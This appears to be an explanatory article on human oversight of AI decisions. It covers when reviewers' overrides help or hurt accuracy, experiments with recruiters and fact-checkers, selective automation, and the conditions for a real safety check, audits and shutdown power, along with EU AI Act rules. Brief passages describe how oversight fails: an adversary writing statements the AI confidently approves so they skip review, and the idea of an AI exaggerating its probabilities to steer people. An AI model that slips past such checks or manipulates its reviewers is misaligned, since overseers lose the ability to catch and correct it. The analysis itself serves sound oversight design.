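To improve on the accuracy of a 90% accurate AI, a reviewer must be more than 9 times as likely to correct a wrong output as to spoil a right one. With a 99% accurate AI, she must be more than 99 times as likely. Even if she corrects every error it makes, she lowers accuracy if she spoils more than about 1% of its correct outputs.

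A reviewer can therefore go from helpful to harmful without getting any worse at her job. Suppose she catches 60% of errors and spoils 5% of correct outputs, a ratio of 12:

| AI's accuracy | Ratio needed | Errors corrected per 1,000 | Right answers spoiled per 1,000 | Accuracy after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 120 | 40 | 88.0% |
| 90% | 9 | 60 | 45 | 91.5% |
| 95% | 19 | 30 | 47.5 | 93.3% |
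| 99% | 99 | 6 | 49.5 | 94.7% |

Accuracy after review keeps rising because the AI keeps improving, but above about 92% the AI would do better without her.

In the mammogram study described earlier, readers needed a ratio above 2.3. Very experienced readers were just above that, at about 2.6, while inexperienced readers were at only about 1.

Even a good catch rate isn't enough if the reviewer can't tell when to use her own judgment. Suppose a 90% accurate AI and an 80% accurate doctor answer the same yes/no questions, and their errors are independent. In 100 cases:

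| | Doctor right | Doctor wrong |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | 72 | 18 |
| AI wrong | 8 | 2 |

The doctor and the AI disagree on 26 cases, and the AI is right in 18 of those, or 69%. If the doctor's answer always prevails, she corrects 8 of the AI's 10 errors, an excellent catch rate, but she also overturns 18 of its 90 right answers, so accuracy falls from 90% to 80%. The share of errors she corrects (80%) is 4 times the share of right answers she overturns (20%), and it would have to be 9 times that share to keep accuracy at 90%.

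She could still help by overriding the AI only when she is sure. If she is sure in 4 of the 8 cases where she is right and the AI is wrong, and in only 2 of the 18 where she is wrong and the AI is right, accuracy rises to 92%. She then catches half as many of the AI's errors as before, but her ratio is 18.

The doctor and the AI look at the same scan, so their errors are probably not independent. Suppose she is also wrong on 5 of the 10 cases the AI gets wrong, while her overall accuracy stays at 80%. They then disagree on only 20 cases, and the AI is right in 15 of them, or 75%. The more their errors overlap, the less reason she has to trust her own answer over the AI's when they disagree.

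### When some errors are worse than others

So far, every error has counted the same. Let *C* be the harm from an AI error that nobody corrects and *K* the harm from a wrong override. Ignoring the cost of her time, review pays if:

*(1 − p)rC > pfK*

For the doctor whose answer always prevails, overriding the AI does more good than harm if an uncorrected AI error is more than 2.25 times as bad as a wrong override. Suppose it is five times as bad. In 1,000 cases, she corrects 80 AI errors and makes 180 wrong overrides. If each wrong override does one unit of harm, she prevents 400 units and causes 180. A hospital would therefore be wrong to stop her just because her overrides make the decisions less accurate.

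A more accurate AI makes review harder to justify here too. If the AI were 99% accurate, the same doctor's review would be worthwhile only if an uncorrected error were about 25 times as bad as a wrong override. *C* also has to be the harm from the errors she actually catches. The risk of an occasional disastrous mistake by the AI doesn't justify a reviewer who catches only trivial ones.

In medicine, the costs usually depend on the direction of the override. When a radiologist dismisses a flag, she may be sparing a healthy patient treatment or missing a clot. When she adds a clot that the AI missed, she may be saving a life or raising a false alarm. In the earlier example of 1,000 scans, with 88 true flags, 126 false ones and 12 missed clots, the ratio of good overrides to bad ones that she needs (again as a ratio of rates) is very different for the two directions:

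| Type of override | Ratio needed if all errors are equally bad | Ratio needed if a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Dismissing a flag | 0.7 | 14 |
| Adding a clot the AI missed | 64.5 | 3.2 |

If all errors are equally bad, even dismissing the AI's flags at random would improve accuracy, because most of them are false. Almost no radiologist would be accurate enough to justify reporting clots the AI didn't flag. If missing a clot is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, a radiologist needs to be very good at recognising false flags before dismissing any, but only moderately good at spotting missed clots before adding them. A hospital might then let radiologists add findings freely but ask them to get a second opinion before dismissing a flag.

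### Were the recruiters asleep?

The override condition helps settle a dispute about a well-known experiment. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua argues that a better AI can lead to worse decisions because the people using it stop making an effort. He hired 181 professional recruiters to decide which job applicants were good enough at maths to interview. The applications came from an OECD survey that had tested people's maths skills, so the correct decisions were known.

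Each recruiter judged 44 applications, the first 12 of them for practice and with feedback. Some had no AI. The others had an AI that was 75% accurate, 85% accurate or perfect, and the instructions told them roughly how accurate it was. These are the estimates for the last 32 applications, without 19 recruiters who failed an attention check:

| AI | Recommendations followed | Recruiters' accuracy | AI's accuracy alone | Seconds per application |
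|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 72.3% | | 20.2 |
| Weaker | 53% | 75.4% | 75% | 30.2 |
| Better | 74% | 74.4% | 85% | 18.8 |
| Perfect | 85% | 84.8% | 100% | 18.8 |

Dell'Acqua stresses the two middle rows and describes recruiters with the better AI as having fallen "asleep at the wheel". They spent about 11 seconds less on each application than recruiters with the weaker AI, followed more of their AI's recommendations, and made slightly worse decisions.

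The difference in time is clear, but the one-percentage-point gap in accuracy is well within the margin of error (p = 0.52). A second measure, which also accounted for recruiters' confidence in each decision, favoured the weaker AI more strongly, but was only borderline significant (p = 0.05 to 0.06). Recruiters with high-quality AI scored about two points higher than those with no AI, although Mollick's popular account says they made worse decisions.

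In *Human-AI collaboration*, the behavioural economics writer Collins (2024) draws the opposite lesson from the same numbers: the recruiters intervened too much, and the firm should take them off the task. The better AI would have been right 85% of the time on its own, but was right only about 74% of the time with their help. Collins also doubts that the difference in accuracy between the two AIs would replicate. The instructions contained warmer praise for the better AI as well as a higher score, so it is unclear what the recruiters were reacting to.

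The figures in the original paper support Collins on accuracy and allow a rough estimate of the override ratio. In every 100 applications, the better AI was right on 85 and wrong on 15. Recruiters followed 74% of its recommendations and were 74.4% accurate, so they must have corrected about 8 of its errors and overridden about 18 of its right answers. Their catch rate was therefore 52% and their false override rate 22%, a ratio of 2.4. They needed a ratio of 5.7 to match the AI's accuracy.

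This estimate is approximate. The same calculation for the weaker AI gives a catch rate of 95%, which is hard to believe of people who were right 72% of the time on their own. The results for the perfect AI are simpler evidence that recruiters followed AI recommendations too rarely. Although the instructions described it as right more than 99% of the time, recruiters still overrode about 15% of its recommendations, and every override was a mistake.

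Dell'Acqua's mathematical model assumes that a person who makes an effort always finds the right answer, so more effort can only help, and even algorithm aversion improves decisions. Dell'Acqua acknowledges that this assumption rules out an overconfident person who overrides a more accurate AI. But recruiters working alone were wrong more than a quarter of the time, so extra effort could easily have led them to replace good recommendations with bad ones.

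Dell'Acqua may still be right that some recruiters stopped paying attention. By the same rough estimate, recruiters with the better AI left about 7 of its 15 errors uncorrected. That would be overreliance if they could have recognised the errors, but the paper doesn't report how recruiters without AI did on the same applications. The instructions described the AI's mistakes as close calls, so people may have found those applications hard too.

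### Following too little and too much at once

The two complaints can both be true of the same person. Take the 80% accurate doctor and the 90% accurate AI again, with independent errors. Suppose that when they disagree, she switches to the AI's answer half the time, and that she is no more likely to switch when it is right. The table compares this with other ways of handling the 26 disagreements:

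| What she does when they disagree | Right decisions, of 100 | AI errors corrected, of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Always keeps her own answer | 80 | 8 |
| Switches half the time | 85 | 4 |
| Always switches | 90 | 0 |
| Switches only when the AI is right | 98 | 8 |

A psychologist would point out that she rejected the AI's right answer 9 times and would have made better decisions by always deferring. A safety researcher would add that she had the right answer to 8 of the AI's errors but deferred to the AI on 4 of them. If she takes the psychologist's advice and trusts the AI more, she moves towards 90 right decisions and no corrected errors, whereas trusting it less moves her towards 80 right decisions and 8 corrected errors. She can improve on both only by getting better at telling who is right when she and the AI disagree.

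Her hospital could check whether she has this problem by recording her reading before she sees the AI's, and later establishing the right answer for a sample of their disagreements. If she keeps her own answer much more often when she is right than when she is wrong, her discrimination is good, and the hospital can ask whether she is too reluctant or too ready to switch, given the harm each kind of error does. If she keeps it about equally often either way, telling her to trust the AI more or less will only exchange one kind of error for the other.

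## Dividing cases between the AI and people

A hospital could use selective automation, letting the AI decide some cases alone and sending the rest to people, instead of showing a doctor the AI's advice on every case and leaving the decision to her. The aim is complementarity, in which a person and an AI together do better than either would alone. If a 90% accurate AI raises a doctor's accuracy from 80% to 85%, it has helped her, but the two together still do worse than the AI would alone.

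### Most pairs do worse than the better partner

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, an AI alone and the two together. To compare different tasks, the researchers expressed the differences in standard deviations:

| Comparison | Average difference |
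|---|---|
| People with AI, against people alone | +0.64 |
| People with AI, against the better of the two alone | −0.23 |
| The same, where people alone beat the AI | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI alone beat people | −0.54 |

People usually did better with AI than without it, but on average the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. It was common for the combination to beat both only where people alone did better than the AI alone.

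Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust themselves. They illustrate this with a study that used the same set-up for different tasks, each with an AI that was 73% accurate. People spotted fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy alone and 69% with the AI, which was worse than the AI alone. They classified birds with 81% accuracy alone and 90% with the AI.

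The AI was equally accurate at both tasks, so in each one overrides would raise accuracy only if people were more than 2.7 times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to spoil a right one. People reached 90% accuracy on the birds, so they must have corrected at least 63% of the AI's errors. On the hotel reviews, they spoiled more answers than they corrected.

In more than 95% of the systems behind these averages, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Only three experiments gave people and the AI separate parts of the task in advance. Those pairs beat the better partner alone by 0.22 on average, but with so few results, the true figure could easily be zero or negative. About 85% of the results came from tasks where people chose from a fixed set of options. On tasks such as writing or making images, the average was slightly positive (+0.19), but not clearly different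 from zero.

The pattern has held with newer AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which were in the earlier review. People working with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse than whichever of the two did better alone by 0.35. The 0.35 figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 results, because few experiments tested the AI alone, and it falls to 0.20 without the outlying experiments. Pairs did better when people and the AI handled different parts of the task, but this is a correlation. The agents may also have misread some of the papers.

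### Did people have a chance to learn?

In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) object that most of these experiments gave people little chance to learn when to trust the AI. They reexamined the 74 papers behind the 2024 review and found that the typical study was a single session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback. Only 10 of the 74 gave any participants the right answer after each case.

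| Studies | Number of results | Average difference from the better partner |
|---|---|---|
| Without feedback | 272 | −0.17 |
| With feedback | 98 | +0.12 |
| With AI explanations but no feedback | 148 | −0.31 |
| With AI explanations and feedback | 24 | +0.30 |

Perhaps explanations help only after people have learned which kinds tend to accompany wrong answers. But of the four averages, only the −0.31 is clearly different from zero, and the most encouraging one is based on just 24 results. None of the studies varied feedback experimentally, so the results may have been better in studies that provided it for other reasons. Berger and colleagues accept that only new experiments can settle this.

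Even if feedback helps, it could do so in two ways. People might learn to recognise the AI's errors, which complementarity requires, or they might learn that the AI is usually better and start copying it. Copying would bring the pair up to the AI's level but no higher. In three studies with data on individual cases, people learned to follow a better AI over time, provided they had useful signals to learn from. Many jobs lack this kind of feedback. For example, a radiologist who dismisses a flag may never hear about the patient again.

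### A rule for leaving cases to the AI

If people can't reliably tell when to follow the AI, an organisation can make that choice before they see the case. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, propose a rule for this and test it on fact-checking, in a paper they updated in August 2026. (Agarwal and Moehring also worked on the chest X-ray experiment.)

In this set-up, the AI gives each statement a calibrated probability *x* of being true. If the AI decides alone, it picks the more likely answer. It calls a statement true if *x* is 80% and false if *x* is 20%, and has an 80% chance of being right either way. In general, its chance of being right is max(*x*, 1 − *x*).

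Let *V*(*x*) be the share of statements that people classify correctly when they see the probability *x*. The rule is then:

*automate the case if V(x) < max(x, 1 − x), and otherwise send it to a person*

If people reasoned perfectly and cared only about accuracy, this rule would never automate any cases. They could always match the AI by copying it, and anything else they knew could only help. *V*(*x*) falls below the AI's accuracy only when people use its advice badly, so the argument for automation depends on their mistakes as well as on the AI's accuracy.

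An organisation needs to measure *V* only once, by showing people the AI's probabilities and recording how often the people are right. It can then predict how well other arrangements would work instead of testing each one. This assumes that people's accuracy depends only on the probability they see. It must not depend on how the AI words its message, or on whether "50%" describes one uncertain statement or a mixture of statements that the AI thinks are obviously true and obviously false.

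The assumption could fail badly if people's evidence largely duplicated the AI's, as the radiologists' partly did. The overlap was small among the fact-checkers, whose unaided judgments correlated with the AI's at only 0.20 on false statements and 0.13 on true ones.

### The fact-checking experiment

In the first round, 1,501 American adults recruited online judged 30 statements each. Annotators had written the statements from Wikipedia pages, and about 65% were true. The AI was OpenAI's GPT-4o, a leading model at the time, and it had no internet access. For each statement, participants saw the AI's estimate of the probability that it was true, could search the web, and then gave their own estimate. They earned 35 cents for each correct classification, plus a chance of winning $20 that rose with their accuracy. They were told the right answer after each statement.

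People were right 73.5% of the time, while simply copying the AI would have made them right 73.3% of the time. This near-tie hid large differences between cases:

| AI's probability that the statement is true | AI's accuracy alone | Accuracy of people who saw the probability | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24% | 76% | 73% | AI |
| 50% | 50% | 62% | Person |
| 57% | 57% | 64% | Person |
| 81% | 81% | 79% | AI |

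People did better than the AI when its probability was between 33% and 69%, and worse outside that range. Agarwal and colleagues used these results to predict how well five arrangements would work, then tested the arrangements on 2,000 new participants. Each participant judged 40 statements, eight under each arrangement.

| Arrangement | Predicted accuracy | Actual accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| People decide everything without the AI | 67.3% | 68.9% |
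| People decide everything and see the AI's probability | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| People decide everything and see one of three broad probability levels | 73.2% | 72.5% |
| AI decides the clear cases and people decide the rest without its advice | 74.8% | 74.7% |
| AI decides the clear cases and people decide the rest with its advice | 75.1% | 74.9% |

The predictions were all within 1.6 percentage points of the results. The largest error was for people working without the AI, who did better than expected, probably because statements that are easy for the AI are also slightly easier for people.

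Selective automation was 2.6 points more accurate than letting people decide everything with the AI's advice, and 1.6 points more accurate than the AI alone. These gains are modest, but people also spent about 55% less time in total because they no longer had to look at the clear cases.

Advice on the remaining cases barely changed accuracy, which was 74.9% with it and 74.7% without it, a gap well within the margin of error. The AI was unsure about these cases, so its probability contained little information. An organisation that wants people to form their own view of the hard cases could therefore hide the AI's answer with almost no loss of accuracy. The radiology study also recommended keeping the AI's output from most readers.

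A more elaborate system would not have done much better. A statistical formula that combined people's answers with the AI's probabilities reached 75.3% accuracy. The researchers also considered having the AI exaggerate its probabilities, because people tended to follow it too little. They calculated that this would give 74.7% accuracy if people took the exaggerated numbers at face value, but only 73.3% once people learned to discount them, slightly below the 73.5% they predicted for honest advice.

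### Overconfidence, distrust or laziness?

People put in less effort when the AI was confident. They spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI rated it certain to be true than when the AI gave it a 50% chance. This resembles the drop in effort among Dell'Acqua's recruiters, but it did little harm. Agarwal and colleagues estimated how often people would have been right using only what they had found out for themselves. Showing them the AI's probability lowered this rate by 2.7 percentage points on statements the AI rated very likely false, and by only 0.1 points overall.

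Spending less time on a statement also makes sense when the AI is almost certainly right. But people spent less time on these statements and still overrode the AI too often.

This under-response could come from overconfidence (giving one's own information too much weight) or distrust (giving the AI's information too little). To separate the two, the researchers used people's answers without the AI to estimate the quality of their own information. They then compared how people combined that information with the AI's probability to how a perfect reasoner would have combined them. Correcting the overconfidence would have raised accuracy by 1.7 points, and correcting the distrust by only 0.1. A perfect reasoner would have gained 2.2 points.

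The weights from the radiology study's model give a sense of how this works. The fact-checkers gave the AI's information a weight of 0.8 and their own a weight of 1.6. Suppose the two sources are independent, true and false statements are equally common, the AI gives a statement a 90% chance of being true, and a participant's own search suggests only 18%:

| How the participant combines the evidence | Probability that the statement is true | Verdict |
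|---|---|---|
| Perfect reasoning (weights of 1 and 1) | 66% | True |
| The fact-checkers' weights (0.8 and 1.6) | 34% | False |
| The same, with only the distrust corrected (1 and 1.6) | 44% | False |
| The same, with only the overconfidence corrected (0.8 and 1) | 56% | True |

Here the participant already trusts the AI almost as much as she should. She overrides it because she treats a quick search as much stronger evidence than it is. Participants were also too certain of their own judgments. When they said that a statement was definitely false, it was true 29% of the time.

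The radiologists, by contrast, gave the AI's information too little weight, but there was no sign that they overrated their own. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that professionals may know their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs overrate themselves but are more open to advice. This is only a hypothesis, since the two experiments also differed in the task, the AI and the kind of evidence people had.

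These participants saw the right answer after every statement, yet their accuracy barely improved over the session. This is some evidence that showing overconfident people how often they are wrong won't fix the problem, at least within 30 or 40 cases. The study didn't test this directly, because everyone received feedback and the AI gave no explanations.

### A better AI leaves people less to add

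Since *V* describes people rather than the AI, the researchers could also estimate what would happen with a better model. They gave GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, web access and collected its probabilities for 5,000 of the statements. They assumed that people would respond to a given probability from Sol as they had to the same probability from GPT-4o, and didn't run the experiment again.

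| | GPT-4o | GPT-5.6 Sol with web access |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 73.3% | 86.4% |
| People decide everything with its advice | 74.1% | 83.0% |
| Best division of cases | 75.7% | 86.7% |
| Share of cases sent to people | 45.5% | 13.9% |

By this estimate, people would still do better than Sol on 13.9% of the statements. But their advantage on most of these would be small, so sending them to people would raise overall accuracy by only about 0.4 points. In 1,000 statements, people would check 139 to gain about four right answers. At 45 seconds per statement, that is roughly 26 minutes of work for each extra right answer, compared with about 15 minutes with GPT-4o. If people instead decided all 1,000 with Sol's advice, they would make about 34 more errors than Sol would alone.

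The exact numbers are uncertain. The statements that confuse Sol may also be harder for people than those that confused GPT-4o, which could erase even the small gain. People had an advantage over GPT-4o because only they could search the web, but Sol can search it too.

Some of Sol's apparent errors also come from mistakes in the database. The researchers checked 20 cases where Sol disagreed with the official answer and found that the official answer was wrong or ambiguous in 12. If that proportion held for all such disagreements, Sol's real error rate would be closer to 5% than 14%. Wrong labels could distort the people's scores too, so it isn't clear how correcting them would change the comparison between Sol and people.

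### When the AI's confidence doesn't show where people can help

The gain from sending cases to people, compared with leaving everything to the AI, is easy to calculate:

*gain = share of cases sent × (people's accuracy on them − the AI's accuracy on them)*

A large gain is therefore possible only if people are right on many cases that the AI gets wrong and those cases can be identified in advance.

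The Google DeepMind fact-checking study described earlier had both. People were almost 11 percentage points more accurate than its AI on the 14.6% of sentences where the AI was least confident, so sending those sentences to people raised overall accuracy by 1.6 points, to 89.3%.

Jain and colleagues raised it further, to 91.3%, by showing people the search results and quotations that the AI had found, but not its reasoning or verdict. This evidence made people more accurate when the AI was right and did no detectable harm when it was wrong. When people also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict, they did worse than unaided people on the sentences the AI got wrong.

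In a later round, however, the same pool of raters had become much better at the task, and showing them evidence no longer made a significant difference. Showing them the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence now made them less accurate overall. Dividing the sentences between the AI and the raters still helped, with a combined accuracy of 90.3%. An organisation would have to keep measuring how its people perform, because the best arrangement can change as they improve.

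Results on a wider range of tasks are less encouraging. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani et al., 2026) tested GPT-5-mini and more than 420 online participants on questions about science, long documents, facts and deception. The AI alone was right on 68.9% of the test questions, and the best division of questions between the AI and people reached 69.3%, a difference far too small for the study to confirm. People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of questions, so even a perfect division would have gained only about 9 points. On the deception questions, the AI's confidence predicted whether its answers were right no better than chance.

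Shi and colleagues found more room for improvement on their safety tasks. On 12.7% of the items, committees of three people were right and Anthropic's Sonnet model was wrong. Always picking whichever was right would have raised accuracy from 65.3% to 78.0%. People could also help more than a second AI, because the two AI models in the study tended to make the same mistakes.

But nobody knew which items to send to people. The researchers tried 260 combinations of task, confidence measure and human-AI pairing. Even when they picked the best division rule for each combination after seeing the results, accuracy averaged 0.3 points lower than using the AI or people alone, whichever was more accurate. The AI's confidence contained some information, but not enough to pick out the cases where people were right and the AI was wrong.

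### What the accuracy results leave out

Organisations often promise a "human in the loop", meaning that a person takes part in every decision. These results suggest that if accuracy is the only aim and the AI is clearly more accurate than the person, giving her the final say on everything is usually a mistake. She should instead decide the cases where she is more accurate than the AI, if the organisation can identify them. As the AI improves, there may be few such cases or none.

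How far this applies outside fact-checking depends partly on who the people are. The participants were online amateurs checking neutral facts from Wikipedia. A specialist with context such as a patient's history might outperform the AI over a much wider range of probabilities. A hospital would have to measure *V* for its own doctors instead of using the cut-offs of 33% and 69%.

The experiment also treated all errors as equally bad. Suppose an AI gives each of 1,000 patients a 4% chance of a blood clot, and that missing a clot is 20 times as bad as a false alarm. A radiologist finds half of the 40 clots but wrongly flags 5% of the healthy patients:

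| | Right answers | Missed clots | False alarms | Total harm, in false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI reports every scan as clean | 960 | 40 | 0 | 800 |
| Radiologist decides | 932 | 20 | 48 | 448 |

A rule based on accuracy would leave these patients to the AI, even though the radiologist would nearly halve the harm. The method can account for this if the designer measures harm instead of accuracy, but the cut-offs would change.

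Rare disasters are harder to include, because an experiment with a few thousand statements may not contain any. Selective automation also removes people from the cases where the AI is confident, so nobody notices when it is confidently wrong, a concern Shi and colleagues raise about dividing cases by confidence. If an AI is 99% sure on each of 100,000 cases and its probabilities are calibrated, about 1,000 of its decisions will be wrong, and no person will have checked them. That may be acceptable if the errors are minor and unrelated, but not if one of them could be catastrophic or if they all have the same cause.

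Calibration holds only for cases like those used to check it. If the cases change, the AI may still assign 99% confidence to its answers while being right much less often. Agarwal and colleagues point out that a designer can recalibrate the AI when the change is slow, but someone has to keep collecting correct answers to notice the change.

Nobody in the experiment was trying to deceive the AI either. A person who knew that the system skipped human review when the AI was confident could write a false statement that the AI would rate as almost certainly true. The system would then approve it, even if a human fact-checker would have spotted the lie at once.

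## What a human safety check must be able to do

A human safety check is a person in a position to detect and stop AI failures that the system itself would let through. Someone who can't do this isn't a safety check, even if she has the title of overseer or signs off each case. A fact-checker, for example, can't catch a lie that the system never shows her, or one that she sees but can't recognise. Whether a person's corrections outweigh the right answers she spoils is a separate question, which depends on the override condition described earlier.

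A person acting as a safety check needs a real chance of noticing when the AI fails. A radiologist who sees only the AI's verdict has no such chance, and neither does one who sees the scan but can't read it.

She also mustn't make the same errors as the AI. In the earlier example of 1,000 chest scans, the AI missed 12 of the 100 clots. Suppose two radiologists each find 80 of the 100 when they read alone. One makes mistakes unrelated to the AI's, so she finds about 10 of the 12 clots it missed, a catch rate of about 80%. The other struggles with the same faint clots as the AI and finds only 3, a catch rate of 25%. They would still get the same score on a test of how many clots they find.

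She then needs enough time to check, the authority to stop any errors she finds, and confidence that nobody will punish her for doing so. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) describes several cases where overseers lacked these things. In 2020, the British exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise grades, and about 40% of students got lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how the regulator used the algorithm. Polish job centres used an algorithm from 2014 to 2019 to sort unemployed people into three groups that got different levels of support. Advisers had the authority to override it, but some local managers discouraged or banned overrides because they feared scrutiny from above.

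The EDPS adds that overseers must want to prevent the harm in question. It cites an experiment in which 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending got recommendations from either an AI designed to reduce bias or one that wasn't. The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness. An overseer who shares the employer's goals may notice an AI failure that benefits the employer and let it through.

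A weakness in any one of these conditions can undo the others. Suppose a reviewer stops an AI error only if she examines the case, recognises the error, has time to act and is willing to override. In this invented example, each percentage is the share of errors that pass that step after passing the ones before it:

| Situation | Examines | Recognises | Has time | Overrides | Errors stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
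| Starting point | 90% | 60% | 90% | 80% | 39% |
| She gets better at recognising errors | 90% | 90% | 90% | 80% | 58% |
| Her employer never penalises overrides | 90% | 60% | 90% | 100% | 49% |
| She is skilled, but her manager bans overrides | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0% | 0% |

### Approving, auditing, watching and shutting down

People often imagine oversight as someone approving each output before it takes effect, but it can take other forms:

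| Form of oversight | What the person looks at | What she can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Approving each case | One output at a time | An error she recognises in that case |
| Auditing a sample | Some of the outputs, usually afterwards | Further errors of a kind she has found |
| Watching the whole system | Totals and trends | A fault that affects many cases |
| Holding the power to shut it down | Warnings from other people or instruments | Everything the system would have done next |

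Auditing a sample takes much less work than approving every case, but it often misses rare failures. Suppose an auditor checks 300 outputs at random and recognises every error she sees. She has a 95% chance of finding at least one error if the AI is wrong in 1% of cases, but only a 3% chance of finding a disastrous mistake that happens once in 10,000 cases. The EDPS also points out that audits usually happen after the decision has taken effect, when the harm may already be done, and that errors in unsampled cases can go unnoticed.

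It recommends auditing more heavily where the risk is high or the AI is unsure. But an organisation that uses selective automation should also sample the AI's confident decisions at random, because no person would otherwise look at them.

Someone who watches the whole system can notice faults that aren't visible in any single case. The AI in the earlier example flags about 21% of scans. Suppose a fault makes it flag nothing on scans from one machine. A radiologist who sees one of these scans has no reason to be suspicious, since most scans have no flag. But 20 scans in a row without a flag would happen by chance less than 1% of the time. A technician who tracked the flags from each machine could notice such a run without being able to read a scan. She would miss a fault that left the totals unchanged, such as one that made the AI flag the wrong patients at the usual rate.

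The power to shut a system down is useful only if someone finds out that it is failing and the organisation can manage without it. A hospital that has cut its radiology staff because of the AI may have nobody to read the scans if it switches the AI off. Even a person with full authority to switch the AI off will then be reluctant to do so.

Official calls for human control in 2026 have mostly concerned this power. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, November 2026) called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Microsoft's draft code of conduct would require its models to accept shutdown, according to *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (THE Journal, September 2026). A government or company could do both without anyone correcting an AI's individual decisions.

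### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act has rules for both individual decisions and shutdown. Its Article 14 covers "high-risk" systems, which include AI in some regulated products and AI for sensitive purposes such as education, asylum and criminal proceedings. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the current text. Companies that provide these systems must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, they must enable the overseers to:

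- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
- remain aware of the tendency to rely on its output automatically or too much, which the Act calls automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it in a particular situation, or override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

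When a system identifies people remotely, for example from their faces, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anybody acts on it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this requirement for police, migration, border and asylum authorities if they consider it disproportionate.

Article 14 aims oversight especially at risks that remain after providers have met the Act's other requirements. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) lists these requirements, which include risk management, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The overseer is therefore supposed to be an extra safeguard, and a provider can't use her presence to justify selling an inaccurate system. But Article 14 doesn't set a minimum time for reviewing a case or require anyone to measure how many of the system's errors the overseer catches.

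These duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to the sensitive uses that the Act lists, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, which would normally include a hospital's clot detector.

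Systems already in use before those dates are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A private hospital could therefore keep using a clot detector from 2027 indefinitely without Article 14 applying to it, as long as the design doesn't change significantly.

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, argue that the Act's provision on automation bias is poorly designed. As far as they know, this is the first EU law to name a cognitive bias, and automation bias is the only one it names. They found no explanation for this choice in the legislative records. The Act requires that overseers get help to remain aware that they may follow the AI too much, but it doesn't mention algorithm aversion, which may lead them to override a better AI too often.

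They also object that the duty falls on the wrong party, or at least on too few parties. The provider must enable overseers to be aware of automation bias, but the bias arises in the organisation that uses the system. For example, a hospital could buy an AI that comes with an excellent warning about overreliance, then give its radiologists only 90 seconds per scan. The Act requires the hospital to choose overseers with the necessary skills, but the duty about automation bias applies only to the provider.

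Enforcing the duty would also be hard, because to prove that an overseer showed automation bias, a regulator would usually need to know the right decision, and for many decisions nobody does. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the technical standards for the Act should refer to the latest research on how people work with AI, and that both providers and users should be accountable. They also ask whether the law should regulate the risk of automation bias itself instead of only requiring awareness of it.

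A person checking an AI seems to need more than the knowledge that it can be wrong. The students in Skitka's flight experiment knew the computer could be wrong, but still followed most of its wrong instructions.

### Does requiring a human overseer make things worse?

Green (2022) argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* that laws requiring human oversight can do harm. He examined 41 documents on government algorithms, including laws, bills and official guidance. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, as the EU's data protection law does. Others go further, such as a Washington State law that requires "meaningful human review" of high-impact decisions that use facial recognition.

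Green objects first that most research suggests people can't reliably do what these policies ask of them, and second that the policies therefore legitimise bad algorithms. Suppose a welfare agency wants to use an algorithm that often wrongly accuses people of fraud. When critics object, the agency replies that an official will make every final decision. This reassures people enough for the agency to go ahead without fixing the algorithm. When the algorithm accuses an innocent person, the agency and the algorithm's vendor can blame the official who approved the accusation. The EDPS mentions Madeleine Elish's term for such an official, a "moral crumple zone", because the official absorbs the blame as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash.

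The evidence in earlier sections supports much of the first objection, at least for people who approve each case. Green uses "human oversight" to mean judgment when an algorithm produces a particular prediction, so his argument doesn't show that audits or the power to shut a system down are useless. The second objection is harder to test because nobody can directly observe whether the agency would have dropped or improved the algorithm if it hadn't been able to promise a human decision.

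The economist Johannes Walter agrees that human oversight often fails, but thinks it should be tested. In *Human Oversight Done Right*, a comment on an early draft of the AI Act, Walter (2023) proposed a mandatory test for every high-risk use. At its simplest, the test would compare the results of decisions under human oversight with the results the AI would have produced alone. It would also check whether feedback makes the overseers better. Walter cites his own experiment, in which explaining a biased algorithm helped more people spot the bias but didn't improve their decisions, while feedback on past decisions improved both. If oversight still failed the test, Walter argues that the law should limit or prohibit human oversight for that use.

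Walter presents this as a reply to Green, who he says wants to abandon human oversight altogether. Green explicitly rejects abandoning it and proposes "institutional oversight", in which an agency must justify in writing why it should use an algorithm at all and give evidence that any human oversight it plans will work. The agency can't use the algorithm until it has published this justification and the public has reviewed and approved it. Both Walter and Green therefore want evidence that oversight works before anyone relies on it.

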